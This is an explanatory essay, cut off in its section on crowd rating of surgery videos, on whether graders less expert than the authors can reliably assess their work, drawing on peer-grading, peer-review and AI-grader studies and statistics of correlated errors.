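# Can less expert graders reliably assess more expert work?

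## What it takes to grade work better than one's own

People often have to judge work they could not have produced. Students mark the essays of stronger students, jurors weigh the testimony of scientists, newspaper readers decide which reports to believe, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems pay people to rate answers on subjects where the system is more capable than the raters. The grader is the person or AI model that assigns the score or verdict. The expertise gap is how far the grader's own ability in the task lies below that of the person or system that did the work. Researchers have argued for two opposing views of how well graders can do when the gap is wide.

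### Two opposite expectations

On the pessimistic view, judging work takes the same skill as producing it. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) gives the example of English grammar, where people need the same knowledge to write a correct sentence as to recognise one, so someone who cannot write correctly will not spot mistakes either. Kruger and Dunning meant this to apply to other people's work as well as one's own, and tested it partly by showing students other students' grammar tests. If they are right, grading should become less accurate as the expertise gap widens.

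In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued the opposite, that evaluating is easier than generating in most domains. Spectators who could never play professional football can tell which team is ahead, and the sport would not be worth watching if they couldn't. People compare phones they could not build. Employers spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working, and Leike argues that if these assessments carried no information, firms that skipped them would outcompete firms that did them.

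In computer science, there is a large class of problems for which anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but every known method of finding one can take impossibly long. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists, though nobody has proved it. For example, checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while filling one in may take an hour. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search, since the producer has to look through a vast space of possibilities while the grader looks at one candidate. Anyone who can check solutions could in principle also produce one by proposing candidates and testing each in turn, so the two tasks differ in how much searching they require.

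Leike himself lists exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. Buyers of food supplements cannot measure what is in the bottle without laboratory equipment, and poor products flood the market. He also warns that work made to fool the grader may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a more general reason for doubt. When a question has many acceptable answers, answering it requires finding only one of them, but grading requires knowing exactly which answers are acceptable.

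Both expectations can hold, for different tasks. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three ways in which checking can be easier than producing. The advantage can be factual (picking a name from a list is easier than remembering it), computational (as with the sudoku) or aesthetic (people recognise great prose that they could not write). To study the factual kind, they trained language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on invented facts such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models consistently learned to tell right answers from wrong ones before they could supply the right answer. But when the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer and still accepted the old one. So a grader that recognises a right answer may not reject a wrong one. Much depends on how plausible the wrong answer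 is, since "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

A less expert grader can more easily assess work when the hard part was finding the answer and the quality is visible in the finished product. Grammar is harder for such a grader to assess because there is little to search for, and marking requires knowing the same rules as writing.

### Reliability and validity

Researchers test graders by comparing their grades with a reference standard, which may be expert scores, a known right answer or a later outcome, such as whether a patient recovers. Validity is how well the grades track the quality they are supposed to measure. Reliability is how consistently graders score the same work, whether or not the scores are right.

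Suppose five people who read no Portuguese grade an English translation of a Portuguese contract. The English is smooth, and they all score it between 88 and 90 out of 100. A bilingual lawyer finds that the translator reversed the clause about who pays for damage, and gives it 30. The five graders agree closely, but their scores are about 60 points too high. They graded the fluency of the English, a surface cue, because they couldn't check the translation's accuracy.

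Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut the second half of the user's last message in a set of medical conversations, had four AI models reply, and asked graders whether each reply dealt properly with the missing information. Four AI graders agreed moderately well with one another (kappa 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On a sample of 50 replies, they approved 66 to 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. Afrasyab argues that agreement within such a panel shows that its grades are reliable, but not whether they are valid. How lenient the AI graders look depends partly on which clinician they are compared with, since the more lenient clinician's 70% falls within their range.

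### Ranking, scoring and finding the best

A grader can rank the works correctly, give each one the score it deserves, or pick the best one. A grader who succeeds at one of these tasks may fail at the others. In the made-up example below, Ana and Ben grade eight essays whose true quality is known.

| Essay | True quality | Ana's grade | Ben's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 15 | 32 |
| B | 40 | 25 | 41 |
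| C | 50 | 35 | 49 |
| D | 60 | 45 | 62 |
| E | 70 | 55 | 71 |
| F | 80 | 65 | 84 |
| G | 85 | 70 | 88 |
| H | 95 | 80 | 78 |

Ana ranks the essays perfectly, and her grades correlate with true quality at 1.00. But she marks every essay 15 points too low, so with a pass mark of 50 she fails two essays, C and D, that deserve to pass. Ben's scores are off by only about 4 points on average, and his correlation is 0.96, which most researchers would consider very good. Yet he gives the prize to G and puts H, the best essay by 10 points, in third place. He follows the essays up to G well enough but mistakes the unfamiliar argument in H for an error, as one might fear from a grader with less expertise than the writer. This error barely lowers his correlation, because he scores the other seven essays well.

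An imperfect grader can still be useful for picking the best of several works. If quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) of 10 points, the best of ten works will on average lie about 15 points above the mean, and the work picked by a grader whose scores correlate with quality at 0.7 will lie about 11 points above it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* likewise argues that selecting AI outputs with an approximate judge raises expected quality but guarantees nothing about the output selected.

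Peer review is a real case in which the graders are experts. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent 10% of the submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of these papers. Leike reads the other 77% as good news, since a paper takes months to write and a few hours to review. Yet about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the organisers had run the process again. The two figures are consistent because the committees agreed mostly on rejections. If each committee accepts 23 papers out of 100, and half of those are accepted by both, the committees disagree on 23 papers and agree on 77, of which they both reject roughly 65.

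Leike also cites 94% agreement about the papers rated highly enough for a talk. That figure means little if it counts the papers that neither committee picked. Two committees that each picked 3% of papers at random would agree on about 94% of them, because both would leave out nearly every paper.

### The arithmetic of averaging

The usual remedy for noisy grades is to collect more of them. Suppose that each grade equals the true quality of the work plus two errors. The shared error is a mistake that all the graders make in the same direction about a given work, for instance because it reads well. The independent error belongs to one grader alone, who may have been tired or misread a line. Call their standard deviations s and e. The variance of an error is the square of its standard deviation, and the variances of unrelated errors add up, so a single grade has error variance s² + e². When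 one averages n grades, the independent errors partly cancel and their variance falls to e²/n. The shared error stays as it was, because every grade contains the same amount of it. The mean of n grades therefore has error variance

s² + e²/n.

With s = 6 and e = 14 on a 100-point scale, the typical error of the mean falls as follows. The last column gives the typical error if the same graders had no shared error.

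| Number of graders | Typical error, s = 6 and e = 14 | Typical error, s = 0 and e = 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| 25 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| No limit | 6.0 | 0 |

Adding three graders reduces the error by 6 points. Adding more graders beyond the 25th reduces it by at most another 0.6, and the error never falls below 6. If the graders also overrate every work by the same amount, that adds to the error. This makes the scores less accurate but doesn't change the ranking, whereas a shared error that varies from work to work damages both.

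Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For n graders whose errors have pairwise correlation r, a standard formula for that smaller number is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). In the example, r is s²/(s² + e²), or 36/232, which is about 0.16. The 25 graders are therefore equivalent to 5.3 independent ones, and a million graders would be equivalent to 6.4.

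Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for AI graders that chose the better of two answers. Ten graders (five models, each with two styles of prompt) had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent graders. Three much stronger models from three different companies chose correctly 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated more strongly, at 0.56. The experiment does not identify the cause, though mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the correlation, because graders that choose the better answer are all marked wrong when the key is wrong.

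The errors of strong and weak models were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Six strong graders were equivalent to 1.9 independent graders, and adding five weak ones doubled that to 3.8. Accuracy improved much less. On one of the two test sets, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly better than the six strong graders alone but slightly worse than the best three, which reached 93.3%.

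### Condorcet's jury theorem

Majority voting is the counterpart of averaging for yes-or-no verdicts, and the classic result about it is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out its two premises, that each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. If both hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches 100%. Eleven independent voters who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority about 75% of the time, and 101 of them about 98% of the time. If each voter's probability of being right is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Eleven voters who are each right 40% of the time reach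 a correct majority only about 25% of the time.

Graders who are much less expert than the people whose work they judge can still do well as a group, provided each is somewhat better than a coin toss on the question at hand. But if a surface cue pulls most of them towards the wrong answer, the group will do worse than its members do individually.

The independence premise is hard to satisfy. Voters who never speak to one another still see the same evidence, have learned the same concepts and methods, and may be sitting in the same hot room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such common causes make their errors go together. Suppose that in 80 cases out of 100 the evidence is fair and each voter is right 70% of the time, while in the other 20 the evidence misleads and each voter is right 20% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall. Eleven such voters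 reach a correct majority about 74% of the time, only slightly less often than if their errors were independent. A thousand reach one 80% of the time, and adding more voters cannot raise that rate, because the majority is already right in practically all of the fair cases and wrong in practically all of the misleading ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a similar jury theorem, from premises they consider easier to defend, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

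Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared Condorcet's prediction with the results of nine AI models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli scored their answers against the majority answer of 100 people. A majority vote of independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have been about 94% accurate, even after adjusting for some items being harder than others. The actual majority was 72% accurate, no better than the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time, well below what one would expect from nine matching votes. By the formula for dependent graders, the whole panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes.

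### Range restriction

Many studies of grading report the correlation between the grades and a reference standard, which depends on how much the works vary in quality as well as on the grader. Suppose a grader's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the works range from very bad to excellent, with a standard deviation of 20 points in true quality, the grades correlate with quality at 20/√(20² + 10²), or 0.89. If the works are all good, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation drops to 5/√(5² + 10²), or 0.45, although the grader is just as accurate. Statisticians call this drop range restriction. Conversely, adding a few very bad works to the sample raises every grader's correlation.

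Range restriction is especially a problem in research on expert work, where the pieces have often passed some selection already. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts scored research plans that AI systems had written for a lung cancer task, and the reliability of their overall scores was negative. The paper's possible explanations include a poor rating instrument, too little training for the experts and too little difference in quality between the plans. The reliability figure alone is not enough to distinguish between them. Selection has a similar effect in peer review. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* suggests that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary, as one would expect if the strongest papers are close in quality.

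### Experts as the reference standard

When there is no known right answer, researchers usually rely on expert scores, but experts disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used a rubric, a written list of criteria and score levels, after practising with it together for 90 minutes. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores still ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight criteria, below the customary minimum of 0.40. They disagreed more over suicide and self-harm than over attention disorders.

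Much of this disagreement came from a real difference in standards. On how clearly a reply stated the limits of an AI system, Expert C gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5, because hardly any reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. When Expert A gave a 4, Expert C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's opinion, and adding more psychiatrists who hold each standard would only make that average more precise.

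Experts also disagree on factual questions. *NewsBench* (2026) had experts check the claims in AI news reporting. Their agreement was only 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the project relied on its top tier of experts to settle the labels. Researchers sometimes remove a rater who disagrees with the rest of a panel. Kruger and Dunning had eight professional comedians rate 30 jokes, and excluded one whose ratings did not correlate positively with the others'. This raised the panel's reliability from 0.72 to 0.76, but it would have done so even if the excluded comedian was the better judge of jokes.

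Expert disagreement also limits how well any grader can score. Suppose the scores of two expert panels correlate at 0.6. A grader who reported the average verdict of infinitely many such panels would correlate with any single one at √0.6, or about 0.77. A novice whose scores correlate with one panel's at 0.55 is then doing nearly as well as a second expert panel would, but the same 0.55 would be a poor result if the panels correlated at 0.95. Readers therefore cannot judge a study's result without knowing how well experts agree with each other.

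## Students grading other students

When students mark each other's work, some grade classmates who know the subject much better than they do. This gap is modest compared with the one between a juror and a scientist, because everyone is taking the same course. But students' marks are easy to compare with a teacher's, and researchers have done so at every level from primary school to graduate courses.

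### Weak and strong students marking the same test

To test their view of grammar directly, Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question test. Each question showed a sentence with one part underlined, and the student decided whether that part was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. Four to six weeks later, the researchers invited back the 17 students who had scored in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter. They gave each student five classmates' completed tests and asked how many questions each classmate had got right.

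The correlation between each grader's five estimates and the five true scores averaged 0.37 for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones. The weak students' estimates were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the strong students' by about 1.8.

After the grading, the students looked at their own tests again and rated themselves again. The strong students, who were actually at the 89th percentile of the class, raised their estimate from the 70th to the 80th, because seeing other people's mistakes had shown them that the test was harder for others than for themselves. The weak students, who were actually at the 10th percentile, raised their estimate from the 61st to the 65th, a change small enough to be chance. They had just read several tests much better than their own and had not noticed that they were better. This matters for grading because graders who cannot recognize that an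 author knows more than they do won't know when to defer.

The experiment was small, and a correlation based on five tests is very noisy. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.57 for the difference between the two groups, so the strong students' advantage could be large or close to zero. If the two groups varied about equally, the weak students' correlation of 0.37 is well above zero. They could tell better tests from worse ones to some extent, although on average they had answered only 9 of the 20 questions correctly.

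The task was also close to the worst case for a weaker grader, because marking a classmate's test meant making the same 20 judgements again without an answer key. Another possible explanation is carelessness. Students who rushed through the test for course credit may have rushed through the grading too, which would produce a difference between the two groups even if they knew the same amount of grammar.

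Most of the controversy about Kruger and Dunning's work concerns a different finding, that weak performers overestimate themselves. Across their studies, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but believed they were at the 62nd. Critics point out that this pattern can appear even if weak and strong students judge their own performance equally badly. If everyone in a class guesses that they are at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, at about the 12th on average, overestimate themselves by 53 points, while the top quarter, at about the 88th, underestimate themselves by 23. According to Wikipedia's article *Dunning–Kruger effect*, many critics accept that weak performers overestimate themselves but reject the explanation that they lack the skill to notice their mistakes. The criticism applies less to the grading experiment, where Kruger and Dunning compared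 the grades students gave others with those students' actual scores.

### Why the best work may be the hardest to recognise

In a later review, *On Identifying Human Capital*, Dunning (2015) concluded more broadly that most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own, so they fail to recognise genius in others and superior ideas. He also warned organisations against relying on the wisdom of crowds when too few people in the crowd can identify the best idea, because Condorcet's theorem then works in reverse.

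A made-up example shows how this could happen. Carla takes a 20-question test. She knows the answers to the ten easier questions and is wrong about the ten harder ones. She then marks three classmates by comparing their answers with her own.

| Classmate | True score | Carla's mark if their wrong answers differ from hers | Carla's mark if they share her misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev, right on the five easiest | 5 | 5 | 15 |
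| Ella, right on the ten easier questions | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Femi, right on everything | 20 | 10 | 10 |

If the classmates make different mistakes from hers, Carla grades accurately up to her own level but cannot tell whether Femi or Ella is better. If they share her misconceptions, she ranks Femi, the best student, last, because Femi's ten correct answers to the harder questions all look like mistakes to her. A grader's ignorance therefore does more damage when it consists of beliefs that other weak students also hold than when it consists of scattered errors.

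Dunning's chapter is a selective review focused on research that builds on his own work with Kruger. Peer grading in real courses is a useful check on it, partly because student graders usually have an answer key or a rubric, and Carla had neither.

### How closely students' marks match teachers' marks

Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found similar correlations between students' and teachers' marks. Falchikov and Goldfinch (2000) found an average of 0.69 across 48 studies. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Peer assessment in the digital age*, found 0.63 in studies published since 1999, when computer-assisted peer grading began to spread. Sanchez and colleagues (2017) found 0.68 in school classes. Disagreement among teachers limits how high these correlations could be.

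In the studies Falchikov and Goldfinch reviewed, students' marks were closer to their teachers' when students gave one overall judgement, based on criteria they understood well, than when they marked several separate dimensions. Agreement was also closer for academic work than for professional practice. Li and colleagues likewise found lower agreement in medical and clinical subjects. They found higher agreement in graduate courses than among undergraduates or schoolchildren, as one would expect if knowing the subject helps.

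Li and colleagues also found higher agreement when students took part voluntarily, did not mark anonymously, wrote comments as well as giving scores, or helped to develop the criteria. Some of these conditions probably raise agreement because students put more effort into marking. These are comparisons between studies that differ in many other ways, so a teacher who introduced one of these conditions could not count on better marking.

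How much students agree with each other also depends on how subjective the criteria are. *Predictive power of peer assessment* (Biton, 2025) describes an accounting course in which students graded two tasks. The reliability of their grades was 0.79 on the task with objective criteria and 0.50 on the one that called for subjective judgement.

Biton's own study followed about 60 students on a mathematics programme in Israel that prepares people for university. The students first tried to solve a problem alone. Then, in groups of two or three, they wrote their own marking criteria and graded three classmates' solutions. Even without a shared rubric, the groups' scores correlated with those classmates' exam results and with the teacher's grades.

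Biton had also tried a version in which one student solved a problem and a partner graded the solution. Students who had failed to solve the problem declined to grade it, saying they could not assess a solution they had failed to find. They evidently shared Kruger and Dunning's view of grading, but since they graded nothing, nobody knows how well they would have done. In the groups, students who had failed to solve the problem did take part. They asked questions and argued about whether each solution was valid, while those who had solved it explained the steps.

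More recent syntheses tend to focus on how peer assessment affects the students who take part. For example, in a 2026 meta-analysis of 75 studies, Yan and Lao found small to moderate benefits for learning strategies and attitudes, but they did not examine whether the students' marks were accurate.

A more basic limitation is that the pooled correlations cannot show how reliably weak students grade strong work. They average over all pairings of grader and author, and in an ordinary class the grader is better at the subject in about half of them. Picking out the pairings with a weaker grader requires knowing how well each grader did on the same assignment.

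### Estimating each grader's bias and reliability

In massive open online courses (MOOCs), thousands of students grade each other's work. *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech, Do and colleagues, 2013) analysed 63,199 peer grades from two runs of a course on human-computer interaction, in which students designed websites. Students had to grade a training submission correctly before grading their peers. Each student then graded five submissions against a rubric, and Coursera, the course platform, gave every submission the median of its four grades.

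Piech and colleagues tried to do better by estimating three quantities. Each submission u has a true score s(u). Each grader v has a bias b(v), the number of points by which that grader tends to mark too high or too low, and a reliability τ(v), which is high if the grader's marks stay close to the true score once the bias is removed. The grade that v gives to u is then

z = s(u) + b(v) + noise, where the noise has variance 1/τ(v).

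Suppose four students give a submission 62, 78, 88 and 90, for a median of 83. If the first student is known to mark 10 points too low, the third 9 too high and the fourth 10 too high, the corrected grades are 72, 78, 79 and 80, which average 77. The students disagreed much less about the submission than their raw grades suggested.

With known biases and reliabilities, the best estimate of the true score is a weighted average of the corrected grades and the class average μ:

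estimate = (γμ + Σ τ(v)(z(v) − b(v))) / (γ + Σ τ(v)),

where 1/γ is the variance of true scores in the class. Reliable graders have more influence on the result, and the class average has more influence when a submission has few grades or only unreliable ones.

In practice, nobody knows the graders' biases in advance, and estimating them requires the true scores, which can't be worked out without knowing the biases. Piech and colleagues estimated both together. Their method starts from guesses, then repeatedly revises the scores using the current biases and the biases using the revised scores. This works only because each student grades several submissions. A grader who is 10 points below the other graders on one submission and 9 below them on the next begins to look strict.

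They compared several versions. One carried each grader's estimated bias over from earlier assignments, because students who marked strictly one week had some tendency to do so the next (the correlation was 0.33). Another bears directly on the expertise gap. It replaced the separate reliability of each grader by a formula based on the grader's own work, so that the variance of the noise became

1/(θ₁s(v) + θ₀),

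where s(v) is the true score of the grader's own submission. If θ₁ is positive, students who produce better work give less noisy grades, and their grades count for more.

| Method | Typical error, first course | Typical error, second course |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the four grades | 7.95 | 6.43 |
| Correction for bias alone | 5.42 | 4.84 |
| Bias and each grader's reliability | 5.40 | 4.81 |
| The same, with bias carried over | 5.40 | 4.75 |
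| Bias, with reliability based on the grader's own work | 5.30 | 4.73 |

The errors are in percentage points. The best version reduced them by 33% in the first course and 26% in the second, and correcting for bias alone achieved about 95% of that reduction. Also accounting for the quality of the graders' own work made little further difference. Students with better marks were somewhat more reliable graders, but those with the very best marks were slightly less accurate than those with very good marks. The errors in the four-grade median came mostly from differences in how strictly students graded, and strictness has little to do with how much they know.

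### What the students' consensus leaves out

These error figures depend heavily on which grade is treated as correct. For every assignment, staff graded three to five submissions, and about 160 students also graded each one. Piech and colleagues repeatedly drew four of these student grades at random and checked how close they came to the average of all the students' grades. They preferred this average to the staff grade because they thought students and staff differed mainly where the rubric was ambiguous.

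A mistake that most students make moves the four grades and the average of the 160 in the same direction, so this test cannot detect it. The basic model also assumes that the graders' biases average out to zero. If the whole class is 8 points too generous, the estimated true scores are 8 points too high and no grader appears lenient.

An earlier evaluation of the course, which Piech and colleagues cite, estimated that 43% of submissions received a grade more than 10 percentage points away from the staff's. Measured against the students' consensus, the median student grade missed by that much only 19% of the time in the first course. Part of the difference may come from grading errors by individual staff members, but the rest is error the students shared.

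Piech and colleagues noticed one such tendency. Students graded towards the mean, giving weak submissions too many points and strong submissions too few. Presumably they saw this by comparing students' grades with staff grades, because students' grades cannot, on average, differ from the students' own consensus. Correcting for bias as they define it cannot fix this, because that bias adds the same number of points to everything a grader marks.

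Other patterns in their data are harder to reconcile with Dunning's claim. The best and worst submissions were the easiest to grade, and those somewhat below average were the hardest. Students were least biased when they graded work of about the same standard as their own. The weakest students overrated the best submissions, although Dunning's argument implies that they would underrate them. This may be partly because their grades were compared with the class consensus. If the class as a whole gives excellent work too few points, a generous weak student can grade above the consensus and still be close to what the staff would have given. Still, the result suggests that weak students could see that these submissions were good, at least in a design course, where part of the quality is visible on the screen.

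### The same correction in ordinary classes

de Alfaro and Shavlovsky (2023), in *Dynamics of Peer Grading*, examined a larger and more varied collection, with 113,169 reviews of 25,633 submissions from 288 assignments. Teachers in universities and high schools had set these assignments on CrowdGrader, a peer grading website that the two researchers develop. About three quarters of the reviews were for computer science courses.

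Students whose own work was in the bottom 30% of the class made grading errors about 15% larger than average. The average error was about 6 points on a 100-point scale, so the difference was roughly one point. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky had expected a stronger relationship between the quality of students' own work and their grading accuracy. They suggest it was weak because students in one class are fairly similar in ability, clear instructions let most students grade adequately, and grading homework is usually easier than solving it. CrowdGrader also lets students decline a limited number of submissions they can't evaluate and gives them credit for accurate grading, so some of the worst reviews may never have entered the data.

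*Unfolding the Network of Peer Grades* (Mignemi, Chen and Moustaki, 2024) reports a similar result from a more flexible model, which allowed a student's ability, strictness and reliability to be related to each other in any direction. Applied to a biology course and an economics course, the model predicted students' grades better than the model from the online course did, but it did not reveal a clear relationship in either course between how good students were at the subject and how reliably they graded. Students in the biology course differed less in ability than in strictness, and with so little variation in ability, even a real effect of it would be hard to detect. This is range restriction in the graders instead of the work.

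The correction that had removed between a quarter and a third of the error in the online course brought no benefit on CrowdGrader, where De Alfaro and Shavlovsky compared it with dropping the highest and lowest grades and averaging the rest. They also tried many variations, but none consistently reduced the error by more than 10%.

To find out why, they asked whether the largest errors came from particular students or particular submissions. They first counted a review as badly wrong if it differed from the instructor's grade by more than 20% of the grading range. Knowing that one review of a submission was badly wrong removed about 8% of the uncertainty about whether another review of it was too. For two reviews by the same student, the figure was less than 2%. On this measure, large errors clustered about five times as strongly on submissions as on students. A method that identifies careless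 graders and gives them less weight therefore has little information to use.

When de Alfaro and Shavlovsky replaced the instructor's grade with the students' consensus, the difference disappeared, and both figures were about 2%. If an instructor disagrees with everyone who reviewed a submission, all the reviews are wrong by the instructor's standard, even if they match the students' consensus. The same pattern would appear if the instructor had made the mistake. Still, it is direct evidence that students as a group sometimes disagree with their instructor, and comparing reviews only with the students' consensus hides this disagreement.

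Students and instructors may disagree more about essays. In computer science, students' marks were on average 7.5 points away from the instructor's and 6.3 away from the students' consensus. In the only English assignment with enough instructor-graded submissions, students' marks were 17.2 points away from the instructor's, although across English courses they were only 8.4 away from the students' consensus. Two business assignments showed a similar gap, with marks 16.5 points away from the instructor's against 7.7 from the students' consensus. Three assignments are limited evidence, but the figures are consistent with students sharing a standard for essays that differs from their teachers'.

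### Mistakes that nearly everyone misses

A course on algorithms at the University of Hamburg is an example of such a shared error. In *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures*, Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg (2015) had teaching assistants grade all the homework of 219 students. About six students also graded each submission. The graders had a sample solution and a description of common errors. The researchers then tried several statistical methods for combining the students' grades, including one based on the model from the online course and others that used only rankings. None improved on the plain average.

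The statistical correction worked very well when Sajjadi and colleagues tested it on artificial grades from graders with fixed biases and independent errors. With only four grades per submission, it was as accurate as averaging nine. It failed on real grades because the students made a different kind of mistake. Quite a number of submissions received no points from the teaching assistants but moderate to high marks from the students. Typically the solution was wrong, and many of the student graders missed the error and gave it full marks.

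If six students all give a wrong solution high marks, no method that uses only the students' grades can correct the error, because a correct solution could receive the same marks. Adding graders would help only if enough of them understood the problem. Comparing the students' grades with the teaching assistants' could show which students are generally too generous, but a student who is reliable on most exercises may still misunderstand one of them. An algorithm can look convincing but fail because of a single step, so graders have to follow the reasoning. The sample solution helps less when a student's answer takes a different approach, because the grader has to work out whether it is also correct.

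### Harder questions and better answers

Freeman and Parks (2010), in *How Accurate Is Peer Grading?*, tested whether the difficulty of a question affects how accurately students grade the answers. In an introductory biology course with about 340 students, each student answered five short questions a week and then graded another student's answers, using a model answer and a rubric for 0, 1 or 2 points. One of the course instructors also marked 490 of these exercises without knowing what grades the students had given. The two sets of marks correlated at 0.61, close to the figures in the meta-analyses.

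However, the students were much too generous. They gave an average of 6.76 points out of 10, about 25% more than the professional's 5.43. The correlation does not show this, just as it did not show Ana's harsh grading in the earlier example.

The students were more lenient on questions that required analysis or the application of ideas to new situations. They gave 0.31 points too many per two-point question on these, compared with 0.15 on questions that tested recall or a standard procedure. Part of this difference could arise because the professional gave the harder questions lower marks, 1.00 on average against 1.32, which left more room for overmarking. But the students also overmarked by a larger share of the points still available above the professional's mark, 31% on the harder questions and 22% on the easier ones. Freeman and Parks conclude that students have trouble grading the same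 kinds of question that they have trouble answering. Having model answers and rubrics for every question did not remove this difficulty.

Working in groups did not help much either. Half the class graded in groups of four, each with one student from the predicted top quarter of the class. The groups' marks were slightly closer to the professional's than individuals' marks were, but the difference could be due to chance. The stronger student may have had the same misunderstanding as the others or may have failed to persuade them, but the study does not distinguish between these explanations.

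Practice can correct students' general tendency to mark too high or too low without making them better at telling which work deserves a higher grade. In *Peer assessment of student-produced mechanics lab report videos*, physics students graded videos of each other's laboratory work. Over a semester, the average difference between their grades and the experts' grades moved towards zero, but individual grades remained just as scattered around the experts' grades.

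Student graders can agree closely with a teacher overall and still undermark the best work. Sadler and Good (2006) studied four middle-school science classes in Massachusetts, where 101 students learned how to evaluate tests, according to the Harvard Gazette. The students' marks correlated with the teacher's at more than 0.9, higher than in almost any study of adults, yet they gave the best students lower marks than the teacher did. If a grader shrinks every difference from the class average by a fifth, a student whom the teacher marks 20 points above average gets only 16 points above it, but the grader's marks still correlate perfectly with the teacher's.

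This could be the failure that Dunning describes, with young graders marking down answers that went beyond their own understanding. The marking scale could also explain it. Graders can only err downward on a perfect test, so any carelessness lowers the average mark. Sajjadi and colleagues saw this in Hamburg, where many submissions with full marks from the teaching assistants received slightly less from the students, because six graders rarely all give the maximum. On a test where even the best answers score below the maximum, random carelessness would raise and lower the marks of excellent work equally often, while graders who cannot follow the work would still mark it down.

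## Laypeople rating surgeons

Researchers in surgery have paid people on the internet with no medical training to score videos of operations, because trainee surgeons need feedback and experienced surgeons have little time to watch the videos. These raters have less relevant training than student graders, who have at least taken the same course as the people they grade.

### How crowd rating works

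Aghdasi, Bly and colleagues (2015), in *Crowd-sourced assessment of surgical skills in cricothyrotomy procedure*, used a typical version of the method. They filmed 26 medical students, trainee surgeons and senior surgeons making an emergency opening in the airway of a model neck. The videos showed only gloved hands, to hide other signs of each person's experience. The graders came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They first had to pick the better of two surgeons shown side by side, an easy test meant mainly to exclude inattentive workers. They also had to read a paragraph that told them to leave the next question blank. Each then watched a video and scored it from 1 to 5 on six questions, such as how carefully the person treated the tissue and how smoothly the operation flowed. Thirty workers graded each video, for 50 cents apiece.

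Aghdasi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between the workers' average scores and those of three expert surgeons who had answered the same questions. The workers finished in 10 hours, compared with 60 days for the surgeons. In four cases the two averages differed by more than 5 points on the 6-to-30 scale, and each time the workers' score was closer to the middle. They gave 15 to 18 points to three weak performers whom the surgeons had given 8 to 12, and 16 points to a strong one whom the surgeons had given 24. Students in the online design course also tended to grade towards the mean.

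Most of the other studies used one of two standard scales, GEARS for robotic surgery or GOALS for keyhole surgery. GEARS has six traits, but graders usually left out the surgeon's autonomy and scored the other five: depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, force applied to tissue and control of the robot. Each trait is scored from 1 to 5, so totals run from 5 to 25. A surgeon whose instruments keep overshooting their target gets 1 for depth perception. GOALS is similar, but graders can usually judge only four of its traits from video, so those totals run from 4 to 20.

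### Early successes

White, Kowalewski and colleagues (2015), in *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skill*, had 49 surgeons from two hospitals perform two robotic exercises on training equipment, with no patient or live tissue. Thirty crowd workers and three experts scored each video. Agreement between the two groups' average scores, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was 0.84 on one exercise and 0.92 on the other. Alpha tends to be higher than a correlation. If the crowd's and the experts' scores were equally spread out, these values correspond to correlations of about 0.72 and 0.85.

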